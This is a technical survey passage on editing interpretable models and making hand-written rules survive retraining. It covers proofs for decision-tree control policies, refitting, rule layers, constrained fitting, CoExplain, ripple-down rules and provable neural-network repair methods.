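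An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, treat the two kinds of rule separately in decision trees that control a building's heating and cooling. Each leaf holds a target temperature. If a room is too cold, the target must be above the room's current temperature, and if it is too warm, the target must be below. A program works out the region of every leaf, checks the leaves that handle uncomfortable rooms, and overwrites any failing target with the middle of the comfort range. It corrected 88 of 1,646 leaves in the tree for Tucson and none of 599 in the tree for Pittsburgh. (If a leaf covers both comfortable and uncomfortable rooms, an editor has to split it first, or the edit will also change the target for comfortable rooms.)

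This guarantees that the system always pushes an uncomfortable room in the right direction, but An and colleagues concede that the room may still overshoot. Whether a comfortable room stays comfortable also depends on the weather and the people inside, so they could only estimate the probability by sampling likely conditions and running them through a learned model of the building. The estimate was about 95 percent in both cities.

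A controller can also fail completely at its task even when its actions are proved to follow the rules. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs to control a simulated steel mill, which flattens a slab in repeated passes. The solver Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs would roll the slab thinner than the target, exceed the limit for one pass, or request a negative reduction. Yet the best program got stuck in 5 of 42 unfamiliar scenarios.

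In one of them, the program had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. When the slab reached 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to lose, which was 0.000015 mm over the limit for one pass. The program's finishing step applies only within that limit, so another branch requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions under 1 mm, so the slab didn't change and the program repeated the request until time ran out.

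All three rules held throughout, since a policy that does nothing rarely breaks a prohibition. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more rule would have exposed the problem: if at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is possible, roll at least 1 mm. This rule is also about actions, but it is meant to guarantee progress. The same program also exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test scenarios, compared with 4 for a simple hand-written controller. The proofs didn't cover those limits because force and torque are consequences of an action.

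The proofs can also be wrong if the software that produces them has a bug. An early version of the team's checker wrongly reported a further rule as proved for 63 programs because it kept outdated values for code it couldn't translate.

### Proofs that include the environment

A solver needs the environment's equations as well as the policy to prove an outcome. Bastani and colleagues didn't have the equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simplified game with one paddle at the bottom of the screen and a wall at the top. The ball bounces without friction, and five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position.

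They wanted to prove that the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts. No solver can check infinitely many steps one by one, so they proved a claim that repeats itself. If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it is back in the upper half within

t_max = 2 × height / minimum vertical speed = 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps.

If this holds from every starting state in the upper half, it also holds from the state in which the ball returns, and so on forever. The ball moves linearly between bounces and the tree's tests are linear, so Z3 can search all the starting states for a counterexample.

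A 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the edited tree never loses.

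This is the clearest case of a hand edit followed by a proof of the outcome, but the proof applies to a very simple game and assumes a minimum ball speed. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the counterexample, so changing the environment can work as well as changing the policy. The original network didn't fail on this counterexample, so a decision tree copied from a network can have faults the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network had faults of its own.

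Their other example was cart-pole, in which a cart moves to keep the pole on top of it upright. The physics is nonlinear, so they used a linear approximation and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, starting from states close to upright. The tree had one test and two leaves. For a different tree, they used a more accurate polynomial approximation (a degree-5 Taylor expansion) and proved that the system returns to balance from any state within 0.03 of perfect balance in each coordinate.

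A proof that covers only ten steps is too short to establish that a policy is safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined six cart-pole policies with near-maximal average scores, including three they had extracted with VIPER. All six were proved safe for ten steps, but none for 200, and the proof for one stopped at step 27. One of the VIPER trees dropped the pole or left the track from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test with 1,000 runs would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of finding such a failure.

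Their verifier tracks sets of states instead of single runs. It starts with a box containing all the starting states and splits it along the tree's tests, so that each piece has a single action. It then uses the physics to calculate where each piece moves, draws a slightly too large box around the result, and repeats. If no box ever leaves the safe region, the policy is safe from every starting state. If one does, the policy may still be safe, because the boxes contain some states that the agent can't reach.

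When a proof fails, VESPA traces the failing boxes back to earlier states, fine-tunes the tree from those states, and verifies the new tree from scratch. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, none of the 12 original trees was safe. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. The same loop without the traced states produced such a tree in 46 runs.

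On cart-pole, the average number of proven steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but most runs exhausted the computer's memory and none reached 200. The average score also fell from 496 to 423. All these proofs require known physics, and the work of proving safety grows with the size of the tree and the number of state features.

VESPA repairs trees by training, but its verifier does not depend on how a tree was produced, so it could also check one that a person has edited. The proof would cover only that tree, and extracting a new tree from the unedited network would lose the edit. A shield leaves the policy unchanged and overrides unsafe actions while the agent runs, but it needs its own proof.

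### Missing features and oversized trees

A rule in a tree can only refer to features that the tree receives. INTERPRETER gets the positions of objects from the Atari game's memory, whereas a robot would need a vision system to supply them. If that system misses a diver, diver_0.x > 0 is false and the submarine doesn't surface, even though the program follows its rule. The features may also leave out a fact that a rule needs. Kohler and colleagues note that the Seaquest agent can't respond to its oxygen level if the features don't include it, so someone would have to add that feature before writing "surface when oxygen is low".

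Other tasks need more rules than a small tree can hold. In Tennis, no INTERPRETER program with up to 64 nodes matched the network. The team extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and wrote a rule to switch between them. This combination worked better than a single program. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues extended the search by fitting about 40,000 small policies to a range of tasks. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, but none reached the threshold for Seaquest, which has 180 state features. The diver line therefore improved a Seaquest program, but no program of that kind has mastered the game so far.

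Larger trees perform better on some tasks but stop being readable. A person can follow one path through the Tucson heating tree but can't keep all 1,646 leaves in mind. Roth and colleagues recall that chess experts struggled to understand an early program whose explanations took the form of a complex tree. A program can still check a tree of this size. An and colleagues had stated their rule in advance, so their program could find the 88 bad leaves without anyone reading the tree. A fault that nobody anticipates, such as the reliance on the opponent in Pong, is much harder to notice in a tree this large.

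One response is to cut the tree down after extraction. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with up to 1,024 leaves and treat every cut as an edit that has to pass a test. Their best method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited, and runs the smaller tree to measure its reward. The reward must be at least

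R_min = min( max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), R_base − Δ )

where R_prev is the previous tree's reward, R_base is the original tree's, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is an absolute floor. With R_base = 500, Δ = 25 and Φ = 400, for example, the successor of a tree that scored 450 needs at least 425. If a batch fails, the method splits it in half and tries each half. It keeps a record of accepted cuts, so that a reviewer can see what each one did to the score.

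The last cut on cart-pole reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering performance. On a lunar landing task, the average reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then recovered to 206 with 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that it is hard to tell which cuts lowered performance. Ringer and Tokic measured readability by the number of leaves and have not yet tested it on people.

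Pruning by visit count is risky for safety rules. A branch that handles a rare emergency gets few visits, and the reward test can prevent its removal only if the emergency occurs during the test runs. A hand-written rule for such a case could be pruned in the same way, so any proof of safety has to be done after pruning.

Language models can also produce readable policies by writing and revising programs directly. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) reports programs that perform about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method on two control tasks. In *Code to Control* (2026), one revision of a Pong program raised its score from −8 to +18. The revised program is ordinary code, so a person can still add a line at the top and know that it will run.

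That certainty disappears if a neural network interprets the rules. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tests a model that judges an agent's actions against an editable tree of written policies. The researchers changed rules in the tree without retraining the model, then tested it on 30 cases whose correct verdict had changed and 30 whose correct verdict had not. The model's safety output was right on all 30 changed cases but only 24 of the others. One edit cut how long an agent may keep data from 90 days to 30. The safety output then flagged six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which the new rule allows. A separate output, which labels actions as compliant or not, still labeled all six newly forbidden cases as compliant.

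## What happens to a hand-written rule when a readable model is trained again?

A fitting procedure picks the model's numbers, w, that make the total error on the training examples as small as possible:

w* = argmin Σᵢ loss(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

An edit changes w but not the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), so this formula contains no record of the edit. The dip in the debt curve therefore comes back after a refit.

Starting the new fit from the edited scores usually doesn't preserve the edits. In a simple additive model, the error is a bowl-shaped function of the scores, so training moves toward the same lowest point wherever it starts. Other additive models consist of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, including any introduced by an edit.

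Refitting a decision tree can even remove the leaf that somebody overwrote, since the new tree may use different tests. In reinforcement learning, the rewards play the role of the records. Seaquest still gives no points for each rescued diver, so a program extracted after more training would probably leave the divers behind again.

### Edit the term or drop the feature?

A hospital could try to keep the asthma pattern out of all future models by deleting the asthma column from its records. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) advises against this because it hides the problem from anyone reading the model and makes it harder to correct. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) recommends letting the model become as biased as it can, looking at what it learned, and then deleting or editing terms.

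The argument depends on correlated features. Suppose a model scores only asthma and wheezing, and the records support −0.5 for asthma and +0.6 for wheezing. Of the patients who wheeze, 40 percent have asthma, compared with 5 percent of the others. If the hospital drops the asthma column and refits, a linear model gives wheezing a score of

0.6 + (−0.5) × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.425

(This is only approximately true in a log-odds model.) The new model understates the risk from wheezing by 0.175, including for patients who don't have asthma. The score is still positive and looks plausible, so an editor would have no reason to question it. If the hospital keeps the column, wheezing stays at 0.6 and the −0.5 is in a separate term, which an editor can delete.

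The two effects are harder to separate in real training. *Explainable boosting machines*, a common kind of additive model, cycle through all features, whether or not they matter. In simulations, *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) found that this tends to give importance to features that merely correlate with the ones that matter. Someone editing one term therefore also has to check the terms for correlated features. Wang and colleagues' GAM Changer helps by sorting features so that those most correlated with the edited range appear first.

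*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the training method can change how strongly a feature appears to affect a model's predictions. It compares two additive models trained to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. One was trained by cycling through the features and showed a clear effect of race. The other was trained by always picking the most useful feature next and showed almost no effect of race, although the two models' losses differed by less than 0.5 percent. A flat curve for race is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores race, because other features may carry the same information.

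In another test, removing the race column from the first model raised the loss by only 0.1 percent overall, but by 6 percent for Asian defendants. The second figure is uncertain because there were only 31 of them. Both figures are relative to a model that uses race freely, so they don't show whether deleting the race term after training would have raised the loss for Asian defendants any less.

Some features may be worth dropping before retraining. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that a model predicting a stand-in for the outcome people care about should exclude any feature that, given the other features, correlates with the stand-in and the true outcome in opposite directions. Asthma seems to fit, because it correlates with fewer deaths under existing care and probably with more deaths among patients sent home.

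These positions conflict less than they seem to. Dropping the asthma column may well be better than keeping its learned score, and editing the score may be better still. But somebody has to repeat the edit after every refit, whereas the column only has to be deleted once. Without that column, no future model can score two patients differently if they differ only in asthma.

### A rule layer outside the model

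The most direct way to preserve a rule is to store it where training can't change it. At IBM, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues built a layer that does this (*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, 2022). In their example, a lender approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and then lowers the age limit to 26. The model, trained on the old records, still rejects a 28-year-old.

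A separate program describes the model's behavior as if–then rules, and the user edits one of them. The layer stores the old rule, the new rule and a way of transforming the input. For a 28-year-old who meets the other conditions, it changes the age to 31, say, and runs the model again. It can then treat the rule in two ways:

- As a soft constraint, the layer returns the model's second answer. The 28-year-old gets a loan if the model would approve the same person at 31, but the model may still refuse.
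- As a hard constraint, the layer returns the user's label whatever the model predicts.

The hard version guarantees by construction that the rule holds for everyone it covers, even after the model is retrained, as long as no two stored rules conflict. Daly and colleagues assume that none do. Retraining may change the if–then description so that a stored rule no longer corresponds to anything in it, so the layer also checks each applicant against the stored rules that the current description doesn't mention.

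Hard constraints can have large side effects. If a user raises the minimum age from 26 to 30, the layer gives the opposite label to anyone who met the old rule but fails the new one. It therefore rejects a 28-year-old even if the model would have approved that person on other grounds.

This may explain why hard constraints did poorly in a later paper from much of the same team. In *FROTE*, Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022) scored models on a combination of agreement with the user's rules and performance on all other cases. On two datasets, hard constraints lowered this score by 0.15 to 0.24 on average, while soft ones barely changed it. But the test was severe, because the team created the "user" rules by altering learned rules at random, such as by reversing a comparison. In Daly and colleagues' tests, which used sensible rules, hard constraints did best on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules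 decide who wins, and soft ones did better on most other data.

Alkan and colleagues also worry that patches become hard to maintain as they accumulate. Daly and colleagues themselves describe the layer as a bandage to use until the trained model reflects the new policy.

### Rewriting the training data

Since a refit reproduces whatever is in the examples, another remedy is to put the rule into the examples. *AIMEE* (2022) presents a tool in which users edit if–then rules and the software changes the training data to match. Alkan and colleagues describe a method of this kind in detail:

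1. Relabel the existing cases that contradict the rule, if the owner of the data allows it.
2. Pick some cases that the rule covers, and for each one pick a similar case that it also covers.
3. Create a new case at a random point between the two, and give it the label the rule requires.
4. Retrain the model, and keep the new cases only if the combined score on the training data improves.
5. Repeat until the method reaches a limit on rounds or on the number of new cases.

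For example, an applicant aged 27 who earns 60,000 and one aged 29 who earns 80,000 might produce an artificial applicant aged 28 who earns 70,000, with the label "approve".

On the two datasets where hard constraints did badly, this method raised the combined score by 0.009 to 0.041. It also beat relabeling alone on all eight datasets in the paper. The advantage was largest when the original data contained no cases that the rule covers, which leaves nothing to relabel. Adding too many artificial cases hurts the model elsewhere. *AIMEE* (2023) reports two studies of the tool with 23 participants, who interpreted the rules correctly.

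The method makes agreement with the rule more likely but does not guarantee it for any single applicant. A learner can still get some of the artificial cases wrong. The effect survives a refit if the altered data remain in the training set, but new records that follow the old pattern will dilute it. In the asthma problem, relabeling would also mean recording some survivors as deaths, which would spoil the data for an insurer or anyone else who wants to know what happened.

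### Constraints during fitting

A constraint goes into the fitting procedure itself, which then looks for the most accurate model among those that obey the rule. For the debt curve, the lender could require every score below 3 percent to be at least 0.2. Software for boosted trees commonly offers monotonicity constraints, which rule out any split that would make the prediction fall as a chosen feature rises. In a single decision tree, the lender could fix the first test and the decision in one of its leaves, and leave the rest to the learner. (Researchers have built comparable constraint layers for neural networks.)

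A hard constraint of this kind holds after every refit, as long as it stays in the fitting procedure. Unlike with an edit, the model's other terms adjust to the constraint during fitting. This usually lowers accuracy less than an edit does, but the other terms can learn the pattern that the constraint was supposed to remove.

Interaction terms make this especially easy. Suppose the constraint holds the debt curve at 0.2 in the lowest bin, where the data favor −0.3. If the model also has a debt-and-income term, training can set that term to −0.5 for every income in the same bin. The total is −0.3 again, and the debt curve still looks perfect. Caruana's 2017 slides warn that after a smoothness constraint on one curve, training will "happily" push the detail into interactions unless these have a constraint too. The slides call it cheating to achieve an edit by such shuffling. The lender's rule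 therefore has to limit the sum

f_debt(x) + f_debt,income(x, z) ≥ 0.2

for every debt ratio x below 3 percent and every income z.

A soft penalty is weaker. It adds a cost for breaking the rule, and training weighs this cost against accuracy. Say n applicants fall in the lowest bin, the error grows as n(s + 0.3)² when the score s moves away from −0.3, and the penalty is λ × max(0, 0.2 − s). Training then chooses

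s = λ/(2n) − 0.3

up to a maximum of 0.2, which it reaches only if λ is at least n. With 1,000 applicants and λ = 1,000, the rule holds exactly. A year later the bin contains 2,000 applicants, and the same penalty gives a score of −0.05. Nobody changed the rule or its weight, but the extra records outvoted it.

### Freezing parameters in CoExplain

The last remedy is to freeze the numbers that a person has edited and let training change the others. *Editable XAI* develops this idea in CoExplain, a system in which people write a decision tree and a neural network improves it.

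CoExplain first converts the tree into a network. A test such as x ≥ τ becomes a pair of neurons:

yes = σ(x − τ), no = σ(τ − x)

Here σ is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1, and the two biases contain the threshold τ. The next layers combine the answers. If a path through the tree needs both p and q to be true, its neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), which equals 1 only when both do. The output for a class is the sum of the values of all paths that lead to it, capped at 1. Spare neurons with zero weights leave room for the tree to grow.

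The paper calls this conversion exact, which is true if each test gives 0 or 1. With a smooth step, the network's output can differ from the tree's near a threshold. For example, a tree might approve if x₁ ≥ τ₁, otherwise approve if x₂ ≥ τ₂, and otherwise reject. If x₁ is 0.5 below its threshold and x₂ is 1 below its own, the tree rejects. The network formulas give "approve" σ(−0.5) = 0.378 and "reject" σ(0.5) + σ(1) − 1 = 0.354, so the network approves. Making the steps steeper narrows the range of inputs where this can happen.

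Training can then run in two modes. A threshold update changes only the biases that hold thresholds, and a user can lock a threshold by freezing its two biases. A topology update trains all the weights that aren't frozen, so it can add, remove or rearrange tests. After training in either mode, the software fits a new decision tree to the network's predictions and shows it to the user.

The loss has three parts:

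L = L_data + λ_b L_behavior + λ_t L_topology

L_data measures the network's error on the training records. L_behavior measures how much the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. L_topology concerns the tree edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. The software extracts the tree outside the network, so gradient descent can't use this count directly. Instead, a second model uses the network's weights to estimate the distance. As printed, L_topology compares this estimate with the true distance, which rewards an accurate estimate and only indirectly a small distance. Two sliders let the user set λ_b and λ_t.

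### A locked threshold that stops deciding

Suppose a lender writes this tree and locks the 3 percent threshold:

- If the debt ratio is below 3 percent, approve.
- Otherwise, approve if income is at least 50,000, and reject if not.

The lender's rule gives a loan to every applicant with a ratio below 3 percent. Missed payments then turn out to predict default, so a topology update adds a test above the lender's. The new test rejects applicants who have missed two or more payments and sends everyone else to the old tree.

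| Applicant | Lender's tree | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1%, no missed payments | Approve | Approve |
| Ratio 1%, three missed payments | Approve | Reject |

The frozen biases still hold the number 3, and the test is still in the tree. But applicants with two missed payments never reach that test, so the rule no longer holds for any of them. Freezing a parameter guarantees only its value, but the rule depends on the whole path from the top of the tree.

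The distance penalty may not prevent this, because it counts changes to the tree, not how many people they affect. The new test and its leaf count as two insertions, whether they redirect one applicant or half of them. Raising the unlocked income threshold from 50,000 to 5 million counts as a single update but would reject almost everyone with debts. CoExplain can penalize changes to chosen rules more heavily, which makes such an update less likely but still possible. *Editable XAI* recommends this over freezing whole rules, which can lower accuracy.

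A lender could get a guarantee by checking, after each update, that no leaf that rejects overlaps with "ratio below 3 percent". The check would have to cover the model that makes the decisions. In the CoExplain study, the displayed trees agreed with their networks on about 97 percent of cases, so a network can still violate a rule that its tree follows.

### The study with 43 people

The researchers divided 43 students and other young adults from one university into three groups. One could only read the AI's rules, another could edit them by hand, and the third used CoExplain. Each person worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each dataset in two, trained the AI on one part, and gave participants a guideline rule learned from the other, so that what the participants knew would conflict with what the AI had learned.

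| Average result | Read-only | Hand editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Accuracy on the AI's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

CoExplain recovered about half of the accuracy that hand editing had lost on the original data, in less than half the time. Its trees were also about twice as far from the guideline as the hand-edited ones, as expected if training partly reverses what people write. Accuracy on the guideline data still rose, though the overall difference between the three groups wasn't statistically significant. People in both editing groups predicted the AI's decisions much better than readers did. On house prices, with the rules in view, they were right 89.6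 percent of the time with hand editing and 87.6 percent with CoExplain, compared with 61.9 percent for readers.

These averages can be high even when a rule has been broken. Participants accepted 89.74 percent of the suggested changes. One complained that the system had dropped the bedroom and bathroom features. Another noticed that it kept rejecting house age and thought that "maybe I should just follow the AI". Having a person approve each update protects an old rule only if that person notices when a new test overrides it.

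### Adding exceptions instead of refitting

The lender might want an exception for missed payments. Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed ripple-down rules in the late 1980s for maintaining medical expert systems. With this method, people add such exceptions one at a time and never refit the rules.

Suppose the system approves an applicant with no debt and three missed payments, and an expert disagrees. The expert can't change the old rule, but can attach an exception to it. The system stores the case that prompted each rule and shows the expert the stored cases that the exception might affect. Say one is an applicant with no debt and one missed payment, whom the lender rightly approved. The expert has to choose a condition that separates the two applicants, such as "two or more missed payments". The system then adds the exception and stores the new case with it.

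For applicants with a ratio below 3 percent, the resulting tree makes the same decisions as the one after CoExplain's update. But here a person chose the exception and saw a case whose decision it could not change. The guarantee is proven only for the stored cases. For everyone else, the exception can change only decisions that the old rule would have made. Refitting cannot erase a rule, but later exceptions can narrow it until it covers hardly anyone.

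Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023), in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, ask more generally what a rational edit should look like. They borrow from the theory of belief change, which studies how to absorb new information while giving up as little as possible. Let φ be a yes-or-no classifier and μ a set of cases that an expert says must get a yes. An edit should meet four conditions:

1. The edited classifier says yes to every case in μ.
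2. If φ already did so, nothing changes.
3. The result doesn't depend on how anyone writes φ or μ down.
4. Adding further cases to μ makes no difference if the edited classifier already says yes to them.

In their example, a bank approves people with a high income, their own home and no debts. A fourth feature, whether the person has repaid an earlier loan, plays no role, so the bank approves two of the 16 possible profiles. An experienced employee, Alice, is sure that people with two other profiles also deserve a loan. Bob, who has a low income, no home and no debts, fits one of them. Cindy and Dan, who have low incomes and debts but own their homes, fit the other. All three have repaid an earlier loan.

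The four conditions allow very different edits. Adding just the two profiles brings the total to four approved profiles. Another method widens the classifier step by step until it includes both, and ends up approving anyone with a high income, a home or no debts, which is 14 profiles. A third approves anyone who has repaid a loan and either owns a home or has no debts, which is only six profiles, and takes approval away from a debt-free homeowner with a high income who has never borrowed. Even approving everybody meets all four conditions, so they guarantee the correction but put almost no limit on side effects. A stricter theory from 2021 allows changes only to the listed cases, which rules out any generalization to similar applicants.

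Later edits can also undo earlier ones. Alice next meets Emir, who owns a home but has a low income, debts and no repaid loan. He should not get a loan. If the bank starts from the classifier with 14 profiles and narrows it step by step until it excludes Emir, the resulting classifier also excludes Bob, Cindy and Dan. Each edit meets the conditions for a single edit, but the second undoes the first. Schwind and colleagues avoid this by requiring an edit to satisfy the approvals and rejections together, so the bank has to keep its old corrections and apply them again with each new one.

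## Can a change to a neural network's weights be proved to enforce a rule?

A change to a neural network's weights can be proved to enforce a rule if the rule is precise and the network is small. Proofs for large networks cover far fewer inputs. The editor states the rule and a program computes the weight change, whereas a score or a leaf can be overwritten directly. The hard part is working out exactly how a weight change will affect the output.

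### Two effects of one weight

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the difficulty with a tiny network. For inputs above zero, it computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between 0 and 1 only the first neuron is on, and y = −x. Above 1 both neurons are on, and y stays at −1. The graph consists of straight pieces, and each piece has its own activation pattern, meaning the list of neurons that are on.

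Suppose an editor doubles the weight on x in the second neuron, which becomes ReLU(2x − 1). This changes the slope wherever the neuron is on, and it also moves the point where the neuron turns on from x = 1 to x = 0.5. In a larger network, an exact method has to work out which of many neurons will switch on or off, and this is NP-hard even for a single layer. An exact method from 2020 ran for days on an aircraft network and could repair only three inputs.

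### Holding the pattern fixed

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem with a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original. One copy keeps the old weights and only determines which neurons are on. The other computes the output using that on/off pattern, and all edits go into this copy. Before any edit, the pair behaves exactly like the original network.

With the pattern fixed, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the rest of the calculation is just multiplication and addition. If only one layer changes, the output is linear in the change Δ:

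f(x; Δ) = f(x) + J(x)Δ

J(x) contains the effect of each weight in that layer on the output for input x. The equation is exact, however large Δ is. (It fails if two layers change at once, because their changes multiply.)

Many rules are linear inequalities on the output, A·f(x) ≤ b. "The right label must score higher than every other label" is one example. The repair then amounts to this problem:

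minimize |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + …, subject to A(f(x) + J(x)Δ) ≤ b for every listed input x

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The solver returns the smallest change to the layer that makes the decoupled network satisfy the rule, or proves that no change to that layer can.

### An example with two weights

The tiny network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the rule requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first input, and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let u and v be the changes to the weight on x in the first and second neuron. The new outputs are

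- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5u
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5u + 1.5v

The rule for x = 0.5 requires u to be at least 0.6. With u = 0.6, the rule for x = 1.5 requires v to be at least 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133. These are the smallest changes that work, and they give outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. (The solver may also change the second neuron's bias, but that would cost more.)

The same weights would fail in an ordinary network. The second neuron would become ReLU(2.133x − 1) and turn on at about x = 0.47, which would raise the output at x = 0.5 to −0.733. In the decoupled network, the neuron still turns on at x = 1, but this makes the output jump from −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it.

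Both repaired outputs lie exactly at the rule's limit, because the solver looks for the smallest change. Rounding v to 1.13 gives −0.205 at x = 1.5, which breaks the rule. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) warns that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them, and recommends specifying whether each tool solves the problem for continuous or rounded weights. An editor can allow for rounding by giving the solver a slightly stricter rule.

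### From listed points to whole regions

Now suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Edits to the decoupled network never move the boundaries between pieces. Within each piece the graph is a straight line, which stays within the limits if both its ends do. Checking x = 0.5, x = 1 (approached from each side) and x = 1.5 therefore covers all the infinitely many inputs in the range. The smallest repair is u = −0.2, which gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at those points.

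With more inputs, the pieces become many-sided shapes, and the solver has to check all their corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur could list the corners only along lines and on two-dimensional slices. Their aircraft network, which has 13,350 weights, takes five inputs, so they repaired ten slices through the five-dimensional region where a safety rule applies. The repair took 21 seconds and preserved the correct outputs for all 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had gotten right, whereas fine-tuning made the outputs wrong for 650 of them.

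The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations outside the ten slices. The network still violates the rule in the other 290 cases, although the proof for the slices is valid.

The team repaired a digit-reading network with 88,010 parameters along 100 lines between clear and foggy images. Editing the last layer took 18 seconds and raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5 to 65.5 percent, but lowered accuracy on clear images by 5.9 points. Editing the layer before it lowered accuracy on clear images by only 2.4 points but took 11 minutes.

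They repaired their largest network, SqueezeNet, at listed points. It classifies photos and has 727,626 parameters. Before the repair, it labeled 18.6 percent of 752 difficult photos correctly. Correcting all 752 took eight and a half minutes in the layer with the fewest side effects, and accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 13 to 15 points.

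### REASSURE: a patch around the fault

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that even a tiny weight change can alter outputs far from the fault. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network that outputs zero except near the fault. Their example takes two inputs between 0 and 1:

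f = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The output must stay between 0 and 2. It breaks this rule on only one piece, A, where both neurons are on and f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the corner (1, 1), the output is 3.

The method first looks for a linear correction p such that f + p obeys the rule at every corner of A. Multiplying the output by 2/3 works, so p = −f/3. The outputs at the four corners go from 0, 1.5, 2 and 3 to 0, 1, 1.33 and 2. (The paper's appendix describes this kind of scaling. The correction in its main text, −½x₁ − ½x₂, lowers the output at the corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which breaks the rule.)

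The method then confines the correction to A. It builds a function g that equals 1 on A and drops to 0 a short distance outside, with a number γ that sets how steeply it drops. The patch is

h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

where K is at least as large as p ever gets in either direction. Inside A, g is 1, so the K terms cancel and h = p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output zero and so does the patch. The repaired network f + h has no jumps.

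Fu and Li state three main theorems:

- Soundness: the repaired network meets the specification.
- Completeness: the method finds a patch for any faulty input or region.
- Limited side effects: if γ is large enough, pieces that don't touch A keep their exact outputs, and neighbors of A that obeyed the rule still obey it.

Tao and Thakur (2024) dispute these theorems in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, writing that REASSURE is neither sound nor complete and citing an earlier paper of their own. The formula for h gives the right correction inside a single patched piece. But the soundness proof for several patches relies on the theorem about side effects, which establishes only that a large enough γ exists. Fu and Li leave the question of how large γ must be to future work, so anyone who uses the method should verify the finished network separately.

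The method was tested on a simplified aircraft network with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. The rule required the network to advise "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A list of every piece in the rule's region included 87 faulty ones. Patching them took 2.5 seconds and added about 66 parameters per piece. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after a decoupled repair. None of the 79 correct pieces checked for the mirror-image rule became faulty.

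A patch this local may correct almost nothing beyond the inputs it targets. When Fu and Li repaired 100 misread digits from a test set of 10,000 images, accuracy on that set rose from 98.0 to 99.0 percent. The repaired digits alone account for the whole gain.

They also repaired a version of AlexNet with about 60 million parameters on 50 photos, by attaching the patch near the end of the network. Accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.3 percent. Because the patch is near the end, it acts on the network's internal features rather than on the photos, so the guarantee that it leaves distant inputs alone applies only to those features.

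### Parametric linear relaxation: proof for a whole box

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) shows how to repair a network's behavior on regions of inputs without adding a second copy of the network, but the user has to describe each region by its corners. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, but a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴, too many to list.

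Tao and Thakur's 2024 method, PREPARED, replaces corners with bounds. It asks how high and how low the output can go over the whole box, and expresses both limits in terms of the new weights. Take the network 2·ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = 0. For every x between 1 and 3, the output must be at most 4, but at x = 3 it is 6. The method writes down:

- v ≥ 1w and v ≥ 3w, so v is at least as large as wx for every x in the range
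- h ≥ v + b and h ≥ 0, so h is at least as large as the neuron's output
- 2h ≤ 4, which is the rule

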